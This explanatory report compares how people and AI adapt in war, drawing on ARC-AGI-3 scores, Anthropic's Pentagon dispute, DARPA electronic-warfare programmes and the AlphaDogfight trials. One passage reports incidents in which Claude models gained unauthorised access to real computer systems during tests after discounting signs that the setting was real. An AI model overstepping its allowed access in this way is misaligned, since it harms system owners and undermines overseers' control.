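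The foundation paid 458 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco, where each person could try each game only once. The foundation describes the games as entirely solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each one. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to only 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another.

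When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the newest models under the stricter conditions, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month of 2026 | Keeping only its own written notes | With its maker's memory software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | – |
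| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last column applies when a model can keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. Under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That median covers only people who completed the level, so the model beat the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but that lead lasted about six months.

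So people no longer generally beat AI at working out something new without instructions. It is less clear how far this result extends to war. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. An enemy who learns that you have understood their tactics will change them, so you cannot rely on that understanding as a player can in a game with fixed rules.

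Some of the gain may also come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. The set's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. The result is from July and predates the strongest models in the table.

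How well a machine adapts depends heavily on the type of AI. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested people and several kinds of software on ten new games, with ten lives in each. The median person solved nine games, and a program built to form theories and choose informative experiments solved all ten. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a large neural network, did not complete any level in ten lives, and language models working alone never passed more than one level in any game. In a game that required quick planning to protect allies, the program completed a median of four levels, while people completed a median of zero. By May 2026, *Reason to Play* (2026) found that the best reasoning models progressed through new games much as people do, while deep reinforcement learning still did not.

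These results are hard to apply to weapons. Evidence that reinforcement learning is slow to learn a new game is a poor guide to how a reasoning model would adapt, and a reasoning model's success is a poor guide to how the image classifier in a drone would. A claim that people adapt better than AI therefore needs to specify the kind of AI.

### Anthropic's refusal

The best-known recent appeal to human judgement over AI came from Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, its term for weapons with people entirely out of the loop.

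Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave reliability as the reason for the company's refusal on weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot match the critical judgement that trained troops show every day. But he also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to it. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

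The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, replied on social media that Amodei was "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the US military. His reply was about who has the authority to decide, and did not address whether the models were reliable. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to the news agency AP, he then sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

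Horowitz partly agreed, telling Schneider in an interview that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons. He said they would probably fail the Pentagon's own review, partly because nobody has settled how to test them for such work. But he thought nobody understands the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", and he said the Pentagon was not building such weapons with language models or asking to. In his account, the dispute was about a request that might come one day. The tank-hunting munition he described uses a narrow image classifier, so doubts about Claude do not necessarily apply to it.

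Amodei wrote a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out. The best models could do almost nothing with it at first, but they have improved since, which weakens any argument that they cannot learn something new. A model can still be very good at puzzles and make too many errors to be reliable in a weapon. Suppose a weapon classifies each vehicle correctly 99 times in 100 and encounters 200 vehicles on a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mission without a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to troops, however, and Amodei gave no error rate for them.

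Anthropic's later experience supports some of this worry. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Much of what Ramos calls judgement is the ability to notice when a situation is not as described.

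Horowitz pointed out that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so it cannot consult a model in a distant data centre and must carry its own. The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 has not extended to smaller models. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8 per cent. *Game2Player* (2026) used training aimed at games to roughly double the progress of two small models on a set of downloadable video games. The larger model, with nine billion adjustable parameters, reached 31 per cent progress, though the strongest commercial models got about twice as far. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6 per cent, using software that needs no internet connection. Adaptation without a data link is therefore possible in a puzzle, but it is harder on a computer that has to fit inside a munition and run on its battery than on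 a contest server.

### Whether machines lack something in principle

Ramos makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. He writes that in close combat AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". He reasons that judging intent takes understanding, and that software has only statistical patterns and probabilities.

One can accept that software understands nothing and still doubt that people adapt to new threats better. A commander who wants to know whether the figure in the window will shoot needs an answer that is right often enough, whatever process produces it. "Comparing pixels with stored patterns" is also a poor description of what the best models did in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, whose makers had not supplied the games' rules, invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, rules and planned moves, and corrected its plans as it learned more.

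A better argument for a lasting human advantage is that soldiers share a way of life with the people they watch. They know from their own experience how a frightened person runs, and what a mother does when she sees a rifle. Games made of coloured squares do not test this knowledge. But machines may acquire some of it second-hand. *Reason to Play* suggests that what models have absorbed from text is part of the reason they approach new games more like people than deep reinforcement learning does. It is an open question whether text and video are enough for a machine to read intent on a street in Khowst. The question is testable, which is a reason not to assume that computers are inherently incapable of it.

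Amodei's statement does not support Ramos on this point, because Amodei expects the technology to improve. Ramos also objects that software dehumanises the people it targets by stripping away whatever distinguishes them. That is a moral reason for keeping a person in the decision, and it would hold however well machines adapted.

### The time a fight allows

Adapting during an engagement helps only if it finishes before the engagement does. If $T$ is the time before the threat does its damage, then

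$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{explain}}+t_{\text{act}}<T.$$

If a ship's crew first detect a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, they have 67 seconds to respond. People usually need several minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-3 game, so if the missile behaves in a new way, the crew probably can't work out what it is doing, design a response and carry it out in time. They depend on the defences and drills they already have. They don't have time for the slow, careful reasoning that Rasmussen thought new problems require, so they have to rely on the quick recognition that Klein described, which works best on familiar problems.

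Speed has been a worse problem for large AI models. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 people and seven leading models of 2025 on 100 short games adapted from popular titles. Each person played ten games at normal speed, for two minutes each. When the models played, the software paused the game every second so that they could choose their next moves. The best model still scored 8.5 per cent of the human median. The models achieved almost nothing on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and they did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked.

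The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as the people. At that rate, a model playing without pauses would have handled only the first seven to ten seconds of the game in the two minutes. Newer models may score far better, but ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether they are fast enough, because its designers made it turn-based to test reasoning without reflexes.

Simple control software is faster than people or large models, which is why a Phalanx crew can switch their gun to automatic. The gun responds in time to threats that its designers anticipated. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, argues that a person's approval can become a formality when targets arrive faster than anyone can review them. The person then has no time to use the judgement they were included to provide.

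In the close combat that Ramos writes about, $T$ is sometimes longer, and soldiers can lengthen it. A patrol that is unsure about a figure in a window can take cover, shout, watch for another minute or ask a neighbouring unit by radio. Each brings in new information, and a person on the spot can think of them without anyone having listed them beforehand. This seems to be the strongest support for Ramos's view at present, though it depends on someone deciding to wait. In Khowst, the intercepts indicated that the enemy was getting closer, which made waiting look like the dangerous choice.

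## The view that machines can be built to adapt

A target recogniser trained only on summer images fails in snow, and it keeps failing because it doesn't learn from its mistakes. People who think machines can adapt see this as an engineering problem. If the recogniser has some way to learn, it fails only until it has adapted. People may die in the meantime, but engineers can work on making it adapt faster.

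Software also makes it easier to spread a lesson. Once one drone's software can recognise a new decoy, technicians can copy it to every drone of that type, whereas a soldier has to teach other soldiers. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) blame much of today's slowness to adapt on the way armed forces buy equipment. Governments buy platforms over decades, while the software and AI models inside them need to change within days or hours. Carmakers and other manufacturers already have methods for continuous updating, though Sofia and colleagues accept that these still need proper trials against an adversary.

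There are several ways to build in change. Write a machine's policy as

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is its next action, $h_t$ is the history of what it has sensed and done so far, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training sets. Engineers can let $\theta$ change during a mission. They can keep $\theta$ fixed but train the policy to behave differently as $h_t$ grows, or they can change $\theta$ between missions. A policy with fixed weights has to use its history to adapt, because one that looks only at the latest camera image cannot tell that its last three attempts failed.

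### Changing the weights during a mission

Software that keeps learning after deployment does what researchers call continual learning. In the simplest version, each new example $x_t$ with its correct answer $y_t$ moves the weights a little:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;x_t,y_t).$$

Here $L$ measures the error on that example, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With small steps, a network needs many examples to adapt, while large steps can make it overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The formula also requires someone or something to supply $y_t$, which is seldom easy in combat.

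Haigh has worked on AI in embedded computers for over 30 years. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a talk on AI for radio and radar, she says that deep neural networks cannot learn from a single example while in use (Haigh, 2026). As a compromise, she proposes that engineers train the network before the mission and then freeze all but the last layer, which keeps learning during the mission.

The frozen part turns a signal into a list of features, and the last layer uses those features to choose a label. With 500 features and 20 labels, the last layer has about 10,000 weights, while the whole network may have millions, so a small computer can retrain that layer quickly. But if the frozen part gives two kinds of signal the same features, retraining the last layer cannot separate them. Haigh would also build known physics into the software, so that it does not need scarce examples to learn, say, that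 radio signals weaken with distance.

SAIL-ON, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019, tested whether software could notice a change and recover from it. Some teams invented changes to games and simulations. Others built agents that had to cope with them without being told what had changed or when. The test environments included Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds and a pole balanced on a moving cart.

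One of the agents, HYDRA, had an explicit model of its world, with quantities such as gravity. When its predictions stopped matching what happened, it searched for new values that would make them match again, then planned with the repaired model. This takes far less data than retraining a network, because only a few numbers need to change. But it works only if the model already has a term for whatever changed.

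### Adapting with fixed weights

DeepMind's AdA agent (2023) showed that a machine can learn a new task within minutes without changing its weights. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, on a vast range of randomly generated tasks. Each task had its own goal and its own rules for what happened when objects touched, and AdA often had to discover the rules by experiment. It had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it earned more reward in training by exploring first and using what it learned in later attempts.

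To test AdA, the researchers froze its weights and gave it tasks it had not seen. Its scores rose from attempt to attempt, and on a set of hand-written tasks it improved about as fast as human players. The goals and rules were new, but the physics and the types of object were the same as in training. The world also reset after each attempt, so an early failure had little consequence.

Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) tested a learned policy outside simulation by racing a drone called Swift against three champion pilots on a real course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. The team had prepared for the main change between training and test, which was the move from simulated to real flight. They flew the real drone, measured how its motion and its estimates of its position differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift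 again.

So Swift adapted between flights, through a process that people organised. Its weights were fixed during a race. Human pilots can sometimes recover from a crash, but nobody had trained Swift to do so. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single forward-facing camera, beat former human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. These races show that a learned policy can outfly experts on a course it was trained for, but not what it would do if somebody moved a gate mid-race.

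*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests that kind of change, though on simulated robot arms doing tabletop jobs, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The researchers ran 17 existing policies and changed something partway through each job, for example by moving the tin, blocking the arm's path or interfering with the camera. Without these changes, the policies succeeded 64 to 98 per cent of the time. The changes cut this by 26.5 percentage points on average. The most robust policy fell from 98.5 to 81.8 per cent.

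To find out whether the policies used what they saw after a change, the researchers froze the camera image just before it in some runs. If $S$ is the success rate, with a subscript 1 for runs with a change and 0 for runs without one, the measure is

$$G=(S_{1,\text{live}}-S_{1,\text{frozen}})-(S_{0,\text{live}}-S_{0,\text{frozen}}).$$

A positive $G$ means that live images add more to success after a change than in an ordinary run, as expected of a machine that adapts. All five policies in this experiment had a negative average, from −4.1 to −19.8 points. This measure is harsh because a change that makes the job harder also leaves less success for the images to add. Early trials showed plainer failures, in which policies reached for the place where an object usually stood in training and made the same grasp after the object was gone.

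Pausing the arm after the change raised the success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies and lowered it by 16 for the fifth. A hovering drone might be able to pause too, but a missile can't. Combined changes were much worse than single ones. Five policies succeeded at least 69 per cent of the time under each of four changes on its own, but only 9 to 13 per cent of the time under certain combinations of them.

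According to the benchmark's description, its policies choose each action from the current observation and the instruction, without the history AdA depended on. The language models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 also had fixed weights, but they could keep notes on what they had tried and reason about them. Fixed weights therefore seem to matter less than whether the machine has a memory and enough time to use it.

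### Learning to counter an unknown radar

A traditional jammer identifies a radar, looks it up in a library and transmits the countermeasure that engineers have stored for it. DARPA explains that this works less well as radars change from fixed analogue machines into programmable digital ones with unknown behaviour. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed DARPA's research in this area, compares the library to a rigid playbook that may not cover what the enemy does.

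People can sometimes improvise. According to The National Interest, electronic warfare officers aboard the US Navy's EA-18G Growler, a jamming aircraft, can analyse an unknown signal and work out a way to jam it "to an extent", but the result depends on the skill of the individual officer. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) set out to automate this work. Its method, with the last step that any learning system needs, runs as follows:

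1. **Sense.** The software separates the unknown radar's signal from friendly, neutral and other hostile ones.
2. **Characterise.** It infers from the signal what the radar is doing. A radar that follows one aircraft is usually a more urgent threat than one that scans the whole sky.
3. **Try a response.** It constructs a countermeasure for the inferred threat and transmits it.
4. **Measure the effect.** It watches how the radar behaves. If the radar stops following the aircraft and goes back to searching, the response may have worked.
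5. **Revise.** It keeps the response, alters it or tries another, and remembers the result.

This is a small reinforcement learning problem. Let $\hat r(s,c)$ be the software's estimate of how well countermeasure $c$ works in situation $s$. After it observes an effect $r$, it can update the estimate by

$$\hat r(s,c)\leftarrow \hat r(s,c)+\alpha\,[r-\hat r(s,c)].$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.35 after one complete failure ($r=0$). The software also has to choose between the countermeasure that looks best so far and an untried one that might be better. It can't test every countermeasure in every environment. Haigh's example has nine countermeasures and six environments, which makes 54 combinations. The software measures a few of them directly and estimates the rest from what it can observe about each environment.

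Tilghman argues that adaptive jammers can be fully autonomous within suitable limits, because they don't control a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. That is a good reason to try machine adaptation in jammers first, but success there may not carry over to choosing targets, where one bad decision can kill someone.

### From BLADE to the systems in service

BLADE, a sister programme to ARC, applied the same approach to radio links. *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (ExecutiveBiz, 2016) reported that Lockheed Martin and DARPA flight-tested it on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft. The aircraft collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links, and the system worked to characterise and jam links that changed in response. The company's announcement, *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming*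 (RF Globalnet, 2016), said that BLADE countered new threats "in minutes, not months". DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete. Tilghman expected the technology from the two programmes to be available within five to ten years.

The nearest thing to a successor to ARC is an upgrade to the Growler. The US Navy told Janes that the upgrade uses machine learning against "agile, adaptive, and unknown hostile radars" (*USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack*, 2025). This was almost exactly ARC's goal, though neither Janes nor the trade magazine that covered the contract traces the upgrade to ARC. Boeing should finish its current work on the upgrade by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026). Defense One (2026) writes that machine learning is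 "said to be" a growing part of the Growler's jamming, which leaves it unclear how much of it crews can use today.

Systems already in service rely more on people. EPAWSS, the new electronic warfare system on American F-15s, runs on data files about enemy radars and missiles. *Crows drive EPAWSS readiness in USAFE* (Canales, 2025) describes how an Air Force squadron builds and updates these files. BAE, which makes EPAWSS, told FlightGlobal that it is adding learning functions in steps. According to a Deepwave press release on CoastTV, the Air National Guard already has AI on its F-16s that identifies and ranks complex threats. The release describes sensing and characterising threats, but not software that learns new countermeasures.

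The Angry Kitten jamming pod began as a training aid that imitated enemy jammers, and by March 2026 it was on its way to combat theatres. When an enemy changes its radar tactics, government programmers can update the pod in days, whereas they used to wait months for a contract change, according to DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026). The pod has also flown on a rescue aircraft in tests that included work on reprogramming it by satellite in near real time, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* reports. With a fast enough link, people on the ground could do some of what ARC wanted the aircraft to do alone.

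A test in July 2026 came closer to a machine adapting by itself. L3Harris (2026) announced that its drones, running software from Shield AI, had detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats on a live range without human intervention. According to Unmanned Airspace, the first drones characterised unknown threats and shared the data, and the software then sent later drones along a safe route. The companies reported no failure rates, and avoiding a threat is easier than inventing a way to jam it. Ten years after BLADE's flights, no public report describes an aircraft in service that invents its own countermeasures in combat.

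### Retraining between missions

West and colleagues would focus on adapting machines between engagements. In one of their examples, technicians retrain a drone's recognition model overnight so that it can identify a new enemy uniform by morning. To make this routine, they want machines that record their sensor data in a usable form, and a unit of AI technicians and engineers that deploys with the force. The unit would test each new model in a local simulation and install it within limits that senior officers had already approved. Their formal recommendation allows 24 to 72 hours for an update, though the ideal is 24 to 48.

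Australia already has a unit that regularly sends new data on enemy threats to its military aircraft, and West and colleagues propose the same arrangement for robots. But the Australian forces currently have no trade for maintaining AI models, and a small software change can trigger several stages of certification. Much of the data robots collect is also in formats that units can't use for retraining.

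The US Air Force has tried to counter new signals faster. In the Cold War this could take weeks or months, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). In 2023 Colonel Joshua Koslov, who then commanded the wing responsible for this work, said that quarterly updates for F-15s and B-52s were not good enough and set a goal of three hours. In that time, Breaking Defense (2023) explained, a front-line unit must send in its data, then people and algorithms must find a countermeasure, and the wing must produce files in several formats. After a first exercise, Koslov said in June 2024 that the wing was "very close", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. His successor said in 2025 that the wing had halved its time in some cases, but gave no figure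 in hours.

The value of speed depends on how often the enemy changes. If the enemy changes its method every $D$ hours and an update takes $U$ hours, the force is up to date for a share of the time equal to

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{U}{D}\right).$$

If an enemy changes weekly, a force that takes 48 hours to update is current 71 per cent of the time, and one that takes three hours is current 98 per cent of the time. A force that updates quarterly is never current. These figures hold only if each update works, and the evidence on that is mixed.

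*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also retrained one of the better policies, $\pi_{0.5}$, with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks. It then tested the policy on different tasks with the same kinds of change, made before or during the task.

| What changed | Success before retraining | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Container moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Path blocked | 19.8% | 96.3% |
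| Camera out of position | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| State of the robot arm | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The result with the blocked path is about as good as supporters of this view could hope for, since a modest amount of practice almost removed a serious weakness and the improvement carried over to new tasks. But when the camera was out of position, the policy still failed four times in five, and engineers can't know in advance which kind of weakness the enemy will find. The researchers also knew what had changed and could collect demonstrations of the right response, whereas an army that has just lost six drones may not know why it lost them.

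### Whether adaptation during contact is still unrealistic

West and colleagues call adaptation during contact unrealistic with current technology. The robot arm results support this, since even strong policies made poor use of their observations after an unexpected change. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the claim is too broad if applied to AI in general, though those games pause until the player acts, and the best models are too large for a munition to carry.

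The L3Harris test challenges the claim more directly. The software rerouted the later drones because the first ones had found an unknown threat, so by West and colleagues' own definition it adapted during the mission. The claim is easier to defend if it means that no army can yet issue machines that invent new tactics under fire.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because even when a machine adapts well in a fight, someone has to pass on what it learned to others. But waiting a day or two puts crews at risk. Haigh, quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, warned that a new emitter can be lethal in less than a minute. Overnight retraining therefore comes too late for the first crew to meet the emitter, although it protects the next one.

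### Computing power, feedback and deception

A machine that adapts alone has to carry its computer with it. Many radios and jammers process signals on chips that engineers can rewire through software. Rewiring takes milliseconds, but signals can change in nanoseconds, about a million times faster, according to DARPA's *Processor Reconfiguration for Wideband Spectrum Sensing*. That programme aims for processors that reconfigure themselves within 50 nanoseconds. Couture (2026), in *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot*, says that a complete learning system now fits on a single plug-in card. Couture works for a company in this business, but the trend is plausible, and carrying the computer is becoming less of a problem for aircraft, though a small attack drone has less room and power to spare.

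Feedback is a harder problem because better chips don't provide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile normally misses 30 per cent of the time, but misses 60 per cent of the time against a countermeasure that works. One miss is then only 2 to 1 evidence that the countermeasure works. Five misses in a row would be $2^5=32$ to 1 evidence, but an aircraft with a working countermeasure would survive all five missiles only $0.6^5$, or about 8 per cent, of the time.

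For this reason, ARC was meant to assess a countermeasure by the radar's behaviour, which the aircraft can observe many times before anyone fires. Similar evidence is scarce for a weapon that hunts vehicles. A munition that destroys itself on impact cannot use the result to adapt, and nobody may ever find out whether it hit a tank or a bulldozer.

An enemy who knows that a machine is learning can also try to teach it the wrong thing. A radar crew could pretend that a weak form of jamming had worked, so that the jammer came to rely on it, and then ignore it when an important attack came. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article by the security researcher Ayeza Areej, warns that enemies could use deception to distort what such a system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts. Areej describes this as a coming danger, and says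 the autonomous attacks reported from Ukraine in 2026 did not involve AI adapting to battlefield data.

Designers can make a machine harder to fool by letting it change only a few settings or by requiring more evidence before it adapts. But the more evidence it needs, the longer it keeps using a method that has actually stopped working. Engineers who retrain between missions have time to look for signs of deception and to test the new model against old cases before they install it. If they miss it, though, they will install a model trained on deceptive data in every machine in the fleet.

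## Tactics that machines produce themselves

When a weapon learns its tactics through reinforcement learning, engineers do not write its manoeuvres. In 2020 an AI pilot won a simulated air combat contest by flying straight at its opponents and shooting them head-on, a tactic that air forces forbid in training. Wood attributes whatever such a system does to the people who built and used it. A more useful test of whether the head-on tactic was human is how much of it was already present in what people gave the machine.

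### What people supply

Reinforcement learning needs a score. At each step $t$, the agent (the software in training) observes a situation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which is a number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that differs from one fight to the next, such as the starting positions and the opponent's moves. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent begins by acting roughly at random. The training software then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high totals more likely, and the agent fights again. The formula doesn't specify any manoeuvres, so the agent can learn any way of flying that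 raises the total.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe what a Lockheed Martin team gave the agent that came second in the 2020 contest. The contest's simulator had no bullets. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone in front of its own nose, 2 degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

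$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000.

An untrained agent rarely gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so this score alone would have taught it very little. The team therefore added rewards, partly on fighter pilots' advice, for actions such as pointing the nose at the opponent or closing in from behind. It also deducted points for flying near the 1,000-foot floor, below which an aircraft lost the fight. People also supplied the simulated F-16, exact data on the opponent's position and speed, and thirty opponents in addition to copies of the agent.

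Even a technical setting can shape tactics. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.99, and the networks that flew the aircraft acted 50 times a second. A reward five seconds away therefore counted for $0.99^{250}$, or about 8 per cent, of an immediate one. Nobody described a tactic by choosing that number, but it favours quick gains over patient ones. (Another network, which chose between the flying networks ten times a second, looked further ahead.)

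One of the three flying networks learned to reach the "control zone", an area behind an opponent from which the opponent can't shake off the pursuer. Fighter pilots already had that idea and the engineers rewarded it, so the network only learned how to fly a human tactic. The engineers left out the reward for being behind the opponent when they trained the other two networks. Those two learned to attack from every side, including head-on, an attack the engineers had made possible but had not programmed.

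The team did see the attack before the contest, though. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of fights, and the team kept changing the rewards in response. This gave people control over an attack they had not devised, much as a colonel has control after approving a captain's plan to go round by the stream bed. Watching an agent in tests lets people foresee only the behaviour that turns up in those tests.

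The contest's organisers, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that hand-written rewards speed up learning but often encourage behaviour that nobody intended. Such rewards also limit what an agent can discover, because people have already specified part of the solution. The more people specify, the less of the resulting tactic is the machine's own.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

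DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight trials to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran them. Eight teams entered, and Falco, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, won. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Falco practised against a league of 102 AI agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled even to fly. At the final, in August 2020, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent in 16 of 20 fights.

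Falco then fought a human pilot known only by the call sign Banger, who had over 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and lost all five fights, which lasted about ten minutes in total. Falco made 15 valid gun shots and Banger made none, according to a US Navy squadron commander in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

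Falco usually turned towards its opponent at once, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding. American training rules keep aircraft 500 feet apart and ban gunshots from the front. Banger thought these rules had given him habits that the AI could exploit. The Navy commander said that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to track the target, judge the range, aim ahead of it and avoid a collision, so few pilots would expect the shot to work.

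Pilots already understood this attack but had ruled it out, partly for safety and partly because people can't do it reliably. Falco was precise enough to make it work, at least in this simulator. The DARPA official in charge, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, noticed "some peculiar behaviours" but called the result a "human triumph", according to Verdict, because people had built the winner. That fairly credits the builders, but it doesn't mean Heron's engineers had planned the head-on attack.

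The simulator also made the attack more attractive than it would be in war. Falco only had to point the cone at its target, whereas a real gunner must aim ahead of it. A fight ended as soon as one aircraft had taken enough damage, so the winner never flew through the wreckage, which is a practical reason for pilots to keep their distance. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* notes that the contest had no missiles, radar or wingmen. Falco always had its opponent's exact position, and DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features. Banger did not have to endure the forces of a real turning fight.

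Five fights are also a small sample. A pilot who could beat Falco one time in five, as Lockheed Martin's agent did, would still have a 33 per cent chance ($0.8^5$) of losing five in a row. The number of gun shots is stronger evidence that Banger was outmatched.

The contest also allows a small comparison of human and machine adaptation. The rules barred the agents from learning during the event, but Banger could change his tactics, and he did so within minutes. In the last fight he avoided the early head-on shots and took the combat down to the altitude floor. This was a sensible place to look for a weakness, since Heron's agents had broken the floor in almost half of their defensive fights in earlier trials. But Heron's engineers had trained the agent specifically to remove that fault before the final, months after they saw it. Banger lasted longer than before but still lost.

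### From the simulator to a real fighter

*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that developers loaded AI agents onto the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in December 2022. More flights followed in April 2023, and in September the aircraft spent two weeks in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the developers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 test flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

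Defense News reported that officials refused to say how often the AI won. They said the purpose of the flights was to show that such agents could be tested safely in the air. The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can control a real fighter in a close fight under supervision, but without the win rate they provide no evidence on whether it fights better than a pilot.

The agents needed new limits before they could fly. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulated fights had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke, so engineers added one. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, which ruled out the near-collisions of 2020. Test pilots still found the AI too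 aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

By this stage, people had rejected some of the manoeuvres found in training and altered others, so the tactics were a joint product of people and machines. The 100,000 changed lines average nearly 5,000 per flight, so engineers and pilots did much of the adaptation on the ground.

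Policies can be sensitive to differences far smaller than those between a simulator and an aircraft. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two types of graphics chip and found that their outputs differed by about one millionth. At 50 actions a second, these differences grew until the agent lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team solved this by cutting off the later decimal places. A win rate measured on one machine may therefore not hold on another, even when the policy is the same.

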